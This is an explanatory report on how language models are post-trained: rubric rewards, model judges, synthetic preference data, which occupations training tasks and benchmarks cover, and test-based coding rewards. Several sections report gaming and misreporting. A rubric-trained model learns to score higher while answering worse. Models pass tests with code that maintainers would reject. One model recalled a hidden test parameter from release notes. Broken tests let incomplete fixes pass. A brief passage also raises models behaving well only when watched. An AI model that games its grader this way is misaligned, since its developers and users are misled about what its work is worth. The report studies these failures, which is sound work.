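For exams with an official answer, the choice of AI judge matters very little. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that replacing a panel of judges with its cheapest members changed an answer's score by 0.019 on average. When the researchers removed both the rubric and the official answer, the judges became unreliable and gave inflated scores. A cheap model can therefore grade these exams if someone supplies the right answers. However, the study used ordinary exam answers, and nobody had trained a model to get high scores from these judges.

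### What rubric training has achieved

In the main experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with 16 attempts at each. Compared with training on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The best method showed the judge the entire rubric and asked for a single score, instead of using the weighted sum in the table above.

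GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the model may have gained on HealthBench partly by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has one correct option.

A second experiment is more useful for comparing ways to spend an expert's time. The researchers used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and tested the results on 1,000 others:

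| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall score, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the attempt with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using expert answers as demonstrations gave the lowest score, and using reference answers to build rubrics gave the highest. The rubric method scored 12 points higher than unguided scoring, but using a reference answer without a rubric achieved 7.8 points of that gain. HealthBench also favours rubric training somewhat, because it uses rubrics itself.

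The clearest result for everyday professional work comes from *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, by Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at the data vendor Surge AI. Business writing makes up 39% of the tasks and scheduling 22%. One expert drafted each task, a reference answer and a rubric, which typically had 19 criteria. A second expert reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreement. The first expert also tested each criterion on a model judge, first with an ordinary answer and then with an edited one that should reverse the verdict. These tests exposed some odd errors, such as the judge counting "his heart" as a violation of a criterion against alliteration in a poem.

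After training on about 900 of these tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on new tasks, up from 57.9%. That is about the same as a related model 60 times larger that hadn't had this training. Qwen3-4B also gained 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two benchmarks that the training hadn't used. The researchers ran the training only once, so the exact gains are uncertain. The rubrics reduced marking costs, but the tasks probably remained expensive. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, 900 tasks would cost between $180,000 and $1.8 million.

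Partial credit was essential here. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 73.4% of them would meet all 19 only about 0.3% of the time. With all-or-nothing grading, every attempt in nearly every group would then score zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Giving credit for each criterion lets training distinguish an answer that meets 15 from one that meets 10.

### When the judge disagrees with itself

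A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark each answer five times on every criterion. On HealthBench, the verdicts on more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training, so a model trained on those criteria learns partly from chance.

Their remedy, developed mainly at the Chinese company Tencent, is to ignore criteria whose verdicts mostly reflect noise. With five verdicts per answer, it estimates

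$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{\text{variance between answers} + \text{judge noise}/5}$$

Suppose half the answers have a 90% chance of passing a criterion and the rest have a 10% chance. The variance between answers is 0.16 and the judge's noise is 0.09, so the reliability is 0.16/0.178, or 90%. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the variance is 0.01 and the noise is 0.24, so the reliability is 17%. The method keeps a criterion only if its reliability is probably at least 50% or it is one of the most heavily weighted.

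For a model with 4 billion weights, this raised the average score on five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professional work from 30.6% with standard rubric training to 33.7%. For a model with 30 billion, the average rose from 43.9% to 47.5%. Choosing the criteria carefully mattered, since the smaller model's HealthBench score fell by three points when the researchers removed the same share at random. Removing the randomness from the judge's output made it more consistent but didn't solve the problem, because its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

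Yin and colleagues also had experts compare pairs of the smaller model's answers without a rubric and without knowing which method had produced each answer. The experts preferred the new method on 72 of 100 health questions and the standard method on nine, with 19 ties. In law and finance, the result was 79 to 18. This is unusually good evidence because people judged the answers as a whole. However, both versions of the model had been trained on rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show that either was better than the original model. The team paid the experts the average local wage for data annotation, which suggests they may not have been senior lawyers or doctors.

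### Can a model write the rubric too?

In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as human-written rubrics. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells expert work, so this result runs against their employer's interest. The result suggests that an expert could write the reference answer and let a model write the rubric.

Models write much worse criteria without that answer. *RubricBench* (2026) had models derive criteria from the instruction alone, then use them to predict which of two answers people preferred. The models were about 27 percentage points more accurate when they used human-written criteria. Giving them more computing time to write their own criteria didn't close the gap.

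On financial tasks, the missing expertise can be the correct values. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that matched 81%, 61% and 41% of an expert's criteria on three benchmarks, counting only matches that included the correct value. Other systems found most of the expert's topics but not the values. For example, a rubric might say that an answer must state the company's profit margin without giving the margin, so a judge using that rubric could reward a wrong number.

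Scoring criteria can sometimes come from work that experts have already done. *FinProBench* (2026) takes its criteria from 1,723 documents that finance professionals produced, covering 57 roles, so experts don't have to write them from scratch. Its first test set has only 20 tasks, but a bank with thousands of old reports could use the same approach. Any errors in those reports would carry over into the criteria.

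### How a model can score higher and answer worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI study, reports the most worrying result. The researchers trained a model on medical tasks using a strong judge, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with the original model's. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

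The answers had become more complete but worse overall. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way an answer could mislead someone. Even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, 76.1% of the weight rewards answers for including something.

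This study used rubrics that models had written, and models also made the overall comparisons, so doctors might have reached a different verdict.

A weak judge's passes also become less reliable as training continues. In the medical runs, among criteria the model had just learned to pass, the share of passes that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The most common mistake, almost a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts, as the lenient judge does in the bicarbonate example.

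Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model family. A common precaution against the first bias is to subtract points for length, as Yin and colleagues did. People have similar biases, and Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which an assertive tone and a polished style influenced human annotators.

Other remedies change the rubric:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the way easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. It groups criteria that an answer has to meet together. In the bicarbonate example, a simple version would give no credit unless the answer states the safe dose, and the full-dose answer would score zero.
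- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a different random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed checklist.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while keeping the rubric's original requirements.

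Grouping criteria removes some of the partial credit that helps a weak model learn. The last two methods could save experts from trying to foresee every loophole. But a system that repairs a rubric can only add information that its model contains. If neither the rubric nor the model that revises it contains the fact that a dose is dangerous, the repaired rubric will still reward answers that recommend it.

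### What synthetic comparisons can replace

Synthetic data removes people from an earlier step, producing the training examples. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the same money buys from people and from synthetic data, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). They trained the models to give helpful answers and to summarize Reddit posts, first by having them imitate the preferred answers and then by training them on comparisons between answers.

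To make the synthetic data, a small model wrote conversations, each with two possible answers, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, chose between the answers. Each comparison cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, while a comparison made by a person would cost an estimated $1.30.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
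| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Even the synthetic price could have been lower. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, which accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. With one vote per pair, a comparison would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, though the labels would have been noisier.

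Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that, adding more stopped helping and sometimes did harm. At $1,000, Olmo's helpfulness answers beat the reference answers 79.4% of the time, down from 87.6% at a lower budget, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic examples came from one small model and one judge, so later examples probably added little new.

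By contrast, spending up to $1,000 on human comparisons did little for helpfulness, but at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo. On summaries, human comparisons never caught up with synthetic data. Llama's summaries won 59% of the time after training on $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for the best synthetic result. Qwen's won only 53% of the time with $15,600 of human data, also below its synthetic result.

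Combining the two sources didn't help either. The researchers split $13,000 between them in several ways, with 95 to 99% going to human data. Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of the time, less than with either source alone. The researchers simply pooled the data. A developer might do better by paying people to judge only the cases on which models disagree, but the researchers didn't test that.

The quality of the human data varied. The best source for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines. Another dataset inferred people's preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models did worse after training on it than before. A Reddit comment can get a high score because it is funny or appeared early, so scores are a poor guide to what makes an assistant helpful.

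The evaluation may have favoured synthetic data somewhat, because a model both labelled the synthetic examples and chose the winners in the final test. The researchers checked the judging model's choices against those of two people on 50 comparisons for each task. The model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. But both people belonged to the research team, and 50 comparisons is a small sample.

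The study provides little evidence about specialist skills, because its human price comes from crowd work and most people can judge a summary of a Reddit post. If a lawyer at $140 an hour needs 20 minutes to compare two legal answers, each comparison costs about $47, or 36 times the study's human price, and ten thousand would cost $467,000. That makes synthetic data look even more attractive, provided a model can tell which legal answer is right. If it can't, the developer gets many unreliable labels. The rubric experiment on HealthBench is closer to specialist work. In that experiment, model-written rubrics led to a score 3.9 points higher when the model had a reference answer to work from.

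### Which tasks can machines write?

Models can also write tasks that come with an automatic check. This approach is most developed in software, where a model can, for instance, break a working program so that some of its tests fail, and the task is to make them pass again. Banerjee and colleagues cite projects that generate tasks from existing code, build entire software projects together with their tests, or create simulated tools connected to a database. With the simulated tools, a program can check whether the right records changed, so the tasks can include some office work, such as processing a refund or updating a customer's order.

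People still play a large part in building tasks for less standard office work. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 test tasks for 35 occupations, including reporters and technical salespeople. Workers from the sites Prolific and Upwork sketched the tasks, and AI helped expand each sketch into files, instructions and criteria. An AI agent checked the result for errors, people removed weak criteria, and several agents then attempted the task. About 71% of the tasks survived, somewhat more than the 60% assumed in the earlier cost example.

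That final step kept a task only if the agents' attempts, taken together, met more than 90% of its criteria. This removes impossible tasks, but it also removes work that no current model can do. JobBench is a benchmark, but a developer could make training tasks the same way. A model has to judge whether each attempt meets the criteria. Switching to a less expensive judge cut the cost of marking a full run from at least $38 to about $2 and hardly changed the scores.

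In other professions, the best opportunities are where past work has left a record of the answer, as with existing exams and court decisions. A strong model can extract an exam's questions and marking rules once, and a cheap model can then apply those rules. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model to search four legal databases and predict how a court ruled, with part of the reward based on the recorded judgment. It also derives 12 rubrics for useful searches by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same cases, so the court records helped produce the rubrics too.

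Combining rewards from automatic checks and rubrics seems promising. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. The developer of a medical model could check its diagnosis against the patient's record and use a rubric to grade its explanation.

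A court record shows how the judge ruled, but not whether the lawyer gave the client good advice. A client with a strong case may still have been wise to settle. To train a model to give good advice, the developer would need lawyers to review old cases and say what they would have recommended before anyone knew the outcome.

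## Which kinds of work get little training?

Most of the training tasks that AI developers have published are in mathematics, code and science. Very few are in office work, and none of the public lists has a category for law, management or teaching. The largest American companies don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from benchmarks, the public tests that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks also have few tasks in many of these fields, but models don't always do worse in them than in heavily trained fields.

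### Published training tasks

Some developers release a model's weights together with a technical report on its training. Five such reports count reinforcement-learning tasks by subject. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a small model from the chip company Nvidia, *Olmo 3* (2025) a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) a larger model from the start-up Prime Intellect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) counts only tasks in which the model acts as an agent, using tools such as a search engine. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. The table gives thousands of tasks:

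| Source | Mathematics | Code | Science and general knowledge | Web search | Office work | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 121 | 22 | 135 | none | 0.7 | 71 |
| *Olmo 3* | 30 | 23 | 7 | none | none | 44 |
| *INTELLECT-3* | 21 | 9, plus software repairs (no count) | 29 | 2 | none | 12 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | no count | 31 | no count | 50 | part of 4 | rest of the 4 |
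| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 60 | 58 | 23 | none | part of 36 | 85, plus rest of the 36 |

Nvidia's 690 office tasks make up 0.2% of its total, while mathematics and science account for 73%. The office tasks involve routine jobs, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, in a simulated company with five databases and 26 software tools. In about 1,000 more tasks, which the table counts under "other", the model helps bank customers, for example by unblocking a credit card. DeepSeek's agent tasks are 59% web search and 36% programming.

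Demonstrations show a similar imbalance. About 72% of the 2.27 million examples that one Olmo 3 model was trained to imitate are in mathematics, science or code. The closest thing to office work is a set of about 5,000 examples on handling tables, or 0.2% of the total.

Some of these five mixes share material, so they aren't independent decisions about what matters. Nvidia, the Allen Institute and Prime Intellect all used mathematics problems from the DAPO project. JetBrains took mathematics problems from the Olmo 3 collection and a simulated workplace from Nvidia's collection. Smaller developers rely heavily on free collections like these, so a field missing from them tends to be missing from several models.

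A domain's share of the tasks can also differ from its share of training. Nvidia gave each domain a fixed share of every training step, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't list the shares. Each step used 128 tasks, so if 5% had come from the office set, the model would have gone through all 690 office tasks about every 108 steps. Repetition can therefore give a small set considerable weight, although it can't add kinds of work that the set doesn't contain.

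### Office work in 2026

Nvidia's later reports show the mix changing quickly. In April 2026, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described 21 training environments and 37 datasets, and included office tasks only as part of general tool use. By June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) listed office work as a separate area. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models, including one for office work, then used them to teach its main model. The office specialist learned from a stronger model's attempts at tasks supplied by the data vendor AfterQuery.

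Nvidia tested the result on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional assignments in which the model turns instructions and files into a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. The main model scored 23.2 after demonstrations, 28.9 after general reinforcement learning and 46.7 after learning from the specialists. Over the same stages, its score on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified rose from 63.5 to 71.7. The larger gain in office work, 23.5 points against 8.2, suggests that office work had been undertrained. However, the lower starting score also left more room to improve, and Nvidia had chosen training tasks to resemble GDPval, so the gain in office work more generally may have been smaller.

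According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's employees and outside partners used its latest model in their ordinary work and volunteered records of that use. DeepSeek then built imitations of the business software that appeared in the records and turned cases where the model had failed into new tasks. The company attributes essentially all the gains from this model's post-training to better data and environments, since it used standard training methods. The choice of tasks is therefore very important, and drawing them from these records favours the kinds of work that DeepSeek's employees and partners already do with AI.

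*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, in which the developers used the US government's Standard Occupational Classification to generate tasks across occupations. Neither this report nor DeepSeek's gives the number of tasks in each field, so it is hard to tell how far the balance has shifted. Some developers still concentrate on work that programs can check. For example, the reinforcement learning described in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) consisted entirely of code, command-line work and mathematics.

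Barber and Denain's interviewees also saw training tasks shifting toward office work. Code and mathematics tasks were still the most common, but one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. A list of training tasks from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what leading companies were buying by the end of 2026.

### Which occupations do benchmarks cover?

Benchmarks give only a partial view of private training. An employee of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training tasks outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. But benchmarks influence what developers train on, as Nvidia's use of GDPval shows. They also favour work that is easy to check, much as training does.

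The most detailed comparison with real jobs is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026). They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and what people do in them. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The sampling limited the weight of very large benchmarks, taking only 860 of the 20,020 tasks in the largest one.

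Computing and mathematics dominated the results, although by the researchers' count the field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Some of the neglect elsewhere is unsurprising, because a language model can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. The researchers therefore also estimated how much of each occupation's work is done on a computer. By that estimate, management, law, and architecture and engineering are mostly computer work, but together they supplied only 2.4% of the examples.

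Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used the same database with a different set of 29 benchmarks. Mercor counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks matches five or more benchmark questions. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations. They cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in those occupations, or about 5%.

| Field | Share of work done on a computer | Share of examples in Wang and colleagues | Occupations covered, according to Mercor |
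| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% (about 270) | 21 of 56 |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% (about 60) | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% (about 130) | 19 of 56 |

Law looks barely covered in the third column and well covered in the fourth, mainly because the columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues count examples, while Mercor counts occupations, and law has only seven of those. Twenty-five questions, five for each of five occupations, would be enough to produce Mercor's result, and fewer could be enough because one question can match tasks in several occupations. So about 60 examples could make law one of the smallest fields by volume and also one of the best covered by occupation.

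The choice of benchmarks matters too. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks from each group of occupations so that software wouldn't dominate, and it included its own APEX benchmarks. It found that the benchmarks covered lawyers' work heavily but barely covered the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, although language models could help with much of that work too.

The number of examples is probably the better measure of how much training a field gets, because five questions on contracts can't teach a model contract law. The number of occupations covered is more useful for finding jobs that researchers have overlooked completely. Mercor's map shows many such jobs in healthcare, where benchmarks cover 12 of 89 practitioner occupations, and in education and libraries, where they cover nine of 62. In computing and mathematics, benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations.

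Mercor also found that benchmarks were more likely to cover a task if total wages in its occupation were high. This leaves out many smaller office occupations with middling pay, which together employ a lot of people.

Mercor sells training tasks, and it could sell them for the work it identifies as uncovered. Its estimate that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage includes physical work that language models can't do. Mercor also left out benchmarks that the best models have largely solved, which makes coverage look lower. It calls the results provisional because its 29 benchmarks are an incomplete sample. The finding that software is overrepresented is more reliable, since the academic researchers reached it independently. If anything, Mercor's limit on benchmarks per field would have made the imbalance look smaller.

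### Do models do worse in neglected fields?

JobBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives separate scores for different fields. They chose its tasks using a survey of more than 1,500 workers about which of their duties they would like AI to take over. The table shows the percentage scores of the two best models they tested on the harder half of the tasks. The two companies that made these models have since released stronger ones.

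| Field | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Management | 38.8 | 30.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 46.6 | 40.9 |
| Business and finance | 46.1 | 47.7 |
| Office administration | 47.8 | 42.6 |
| Arts and media | 64.2 | 50.2 |
| Sales, law, science and education | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| All fields | 45.9 | 42.7 |

Computing ranks second from the bottom for both models, when it should be near the top if the amount of training in a field largely determined these scores. Both models do best in arts and media, which has no category of its own in the published training mixes.

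The comparison is rough because different experts drafted the tasks, and tasks in different fields may not be equally hard. JobBench's computing tasks, for example, may be more difficult than its arts tasks. The harder half also has only 65 tasks, or about nine per row.

Management does look weak, as it was the lowest-scoring field in 12 of the 14 tests in which Li and colleagues ran a Claude or GPT model with its own company's agent software. Anthropic's models may have been catching up in management, though. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the management score rose from 16.7 to 38.8, while the computing score rose only from 32.7 to 39.2. This would make sense if Anthropic had added a lot of office work to its training. OpenAI's models improved more in computing, where the score rose 7.8 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, compared with 3.8 points in management.

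A model's score in a field also depends on which part of the job the test includes. On GDPval, the best models scored above 70, while no model that Li and colleagues tested reached 50 on the harder JobBench tasks. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how GDPval prepares the material. In GDPval's task for reporters, the model receives a packet of sources and edits a story. In the JobBench version, the model must compare several years of water-quality data with government guidance, find where contamination exceeded the limits, and prepare material for publication. A model that has learned to write a polished report may still be poor at deciding which of two conflicting files to trust.

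Another test, the Remote Labor Index, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Freelance projects are much more varied than the published training mixes, so this is strong evidence that models can improve quickly outside mathematics and code. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on similar projects. Anthropic could presumably have used the same purchased tasks for Fable and Opus, yet Fable scored about twice as high, so general ability probably matters a lot too. The overall score also doesn't show which kinds of project models improved at most, and it could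 rise sharply while they remained poor at some kinds.

### Languages other than English

Training data in other languages often covers the same mix of subjects as the English data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia combined translated sentences with translations of English examples in mathematics, code and science. A mathematics problem translated into Hindi gives the model practice at reasoning in Hindi, but doesn't teach it to fill in an Indian tax form or write to a local official. Nvidia also translated 45,000 English safety examples into six languages, then filtered out about 10 to 15% in each language because their meaning had changed too much.

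Languages other than English can also make up a shrinking share of the data in later stages of post-training. In *Olmo 3*, the multilingual set makes up 4.3% of the demonstrations and 2.0% of the preference comparisons for the smaller model. The reinforcement-learning mix has no multilingual set, and the developers kept only English conversations from its largest collection of real chats with users. Prime Intellect also kept only English material for the stage of *INTELLECT-3*'s training that taught the model to use tools.

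Even a fairly widely spoken language can lack training material. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics and science problems, about half of them in Korean. The developers had to generate all the Korean problems artificially because too few existed. Korean has tens of millions of speakers and a large technology industry. A language with a few hundred thousand speakers probably has far fewer existing problems, and fewer companies with a reason to write new ones.

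Models can be worse in languages other than English. On MMLU-Pro, an English test of knowledge and reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 78.3 and a similar model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 80.9. On a multilingual version of the test, Nvidia's model scored 59.5 and Alibaba's 77.6. The gap grew from 2.6 points to 18.1, even though Nvidia's model was slightly ahead in competition mathematics and programming. Nvidia's model was also slightly better at translating from English, so it could write the other languages well but was weaker at answering difficult questions in them. Differences in pre-training may explain part of this, since the two companies used different text as well as different tasks.

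### Work with people

O\*NET divides work into taking in information, thinking, producing something and interacting with others. The examples in the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied cluster around two narrower activities, getting information and working with computers. When the researchers weighted each activity by its importance in different jobs, these two accounted for 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment. The benchmarks cover very little interaction with others, although it is part of most jobs, and only two of the 43 fall into the researchers' "social" category.

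Customer service is the main exception in the published training mixes. In the banking tasks in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the model talks to a simulated customer, and the task then checks whether the model changed the right records. Nvidia later trained a specialist model for this kind of conversation, using longer tasks in which each step depends on the previous one. On a test that simulates customer support for a telephone company, the score of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* rose from 55.7 after training on demonstrations to 92.9 at the end of training.

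This very large gain shows that developers can teach some conversational skills once they have suitable tasks. But a support call has a definite goal, and the database shows whether the model reached it. A manager telling an employee that their work isn't good enough may need the employee to improve, stay in the job and still trust the manager afterwards. None of the published mixes describes a task like this. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected more training on long conversations with users, so the range of conversational tasks may widen.

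Counting occupations can hide this gap. In community service, which includes social workers and counsellors, Mercor counts 10 of 14 occupations as covered, about the same share as in law. But a single task can be enough for an occupation to count. Five questions about writing case notes would qualify social work as covered, even if no benchmark tested how to calm a frightened client.

### Long projects and late results

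Training tasks have become much longer. JetBrains limited its model to 10 exchanges with the software per attempt, while Nvidia allowed its specialist model for software 200 and gave another specialist model up to an hour for command-line tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports further gains on very long programming tasks when the model could use up to a million tokens at a time.

Wang and colleagues divided agents' work into steps and found that, in most fields other than computing, business and office work, few benchmark tasks had more than six. In software, where long tasks are common, success rates fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Nvidia's training for its software specialist ignored attempts that ran out of time or exchanges, so the model learned nothing directly from the projects it couldn't finish.

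Developers can score even a long programming task as soon as the model stops, but many decisions at work take much longer to score. If a manager raises the price of a product, sales figures may take a year to show whether this was wise, and even then a new competitor might explain the result. Nvidia's reinforcement learning compared 16 attempts at each task. To do the same for the pricing decision, a developer would need 16 similar companies willing to try different prices and wait for the results. None of the published training mixes describes a task whose score depends on what happens in the real world months later.

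This may partly explain why management gets so few examples despite being 88% computer work. A model can practise writing the memo that announces a price increase, and a judge with a rubric can score the memo the same day, but the model gets much less practice at deciding whether to raise the price.

Conceptual research on AI safety has similar problems. For example, researchers may disagree for years about whether a certain way of training could produce a model that behaves well only when there are signs that people are watching, and current experiments may be unable to settle the question. The "safety" data in the published mixes covers the model's own behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document, rather than this kind of research.

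AI research with a measurable result is better covered. Barber and Denain mention tasks in which a model tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and several of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied involve machine-learning engineering or running the code from published research. None of the 43 benchmarks is about conceptual safety research. AI companies employ experts in AI research who can write such tasks without a vendor, so some of this training could be happening without appearing in any public list.

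## What is left out when only part of a task can be checked?

Even in programming, which gets more training than almost any other skill, a model mostly practises the parts of the work that a program can score. Software tests don't show whether another programmer could understand the code or safely change it next year. Similarly, answer keys for factual questions usually give no credit to a model that admits it doesn't know.

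### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research non-profit METR asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review changes that AI models had written to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had each attempted the same 95 problems, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) had passed the tests.

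The maintainers would have accepted only about 21% of the attempts, counting every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection. Maintainers can be picky, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects really had accepted in the past. They approved only 68% of these. Dividing by that share gives the models a fairer score:

$$\frac{0.21}{0.68} \approx 0.31$$

So even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the changes that passed the tests. The result was similar when METR asked only whether a change was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

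Maintainers rejected some changes for poor quality, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious faults that the tests had missed, such as code that didn't fix the problem or that broke something else. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose, but more attempts passed the tests and fell short only on quality. This would be expected if training had rewarded little besides passing tests. But developers can evidently improve the qualities that tests leave out, since the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models.

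The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But METR also made it easier for the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the changes were small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 harder tasks.

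Newer models still produce a lot of code that maintainers wouldn't want. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, scores whether a maintainer would accept a model's change. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% on it and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 51%. FrontierCode's tasks differ from METR's, so these scores don't show how much models have improved. But the benchmark does show that some tests now measure more than whether code runs, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "cleaner code style" as a feature.

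This is harder to build into training. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. If all of them score 1, training does not favour the better ones.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 35.5% of these problems had tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description didn't ask for. In one of these, the description covered one bug and the tests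 covered three.

OpenAI's audit found about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10%. METR's maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's and METR's findings are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that models often fail, where faulty tests are more common.

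GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the defective problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Training on a test like this would reward the model for memorizing one project's history.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. A model trained on such tasks could learn to do only the part of the job that the tests cover.

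Both benchmarks use tests that programmers on real projects wrote to check a particular change, not every possible solution. The cheap training tasks that developers extract from public code come from the same kind of source, so they probably have many of the same faults.

### More code, but not many more releases

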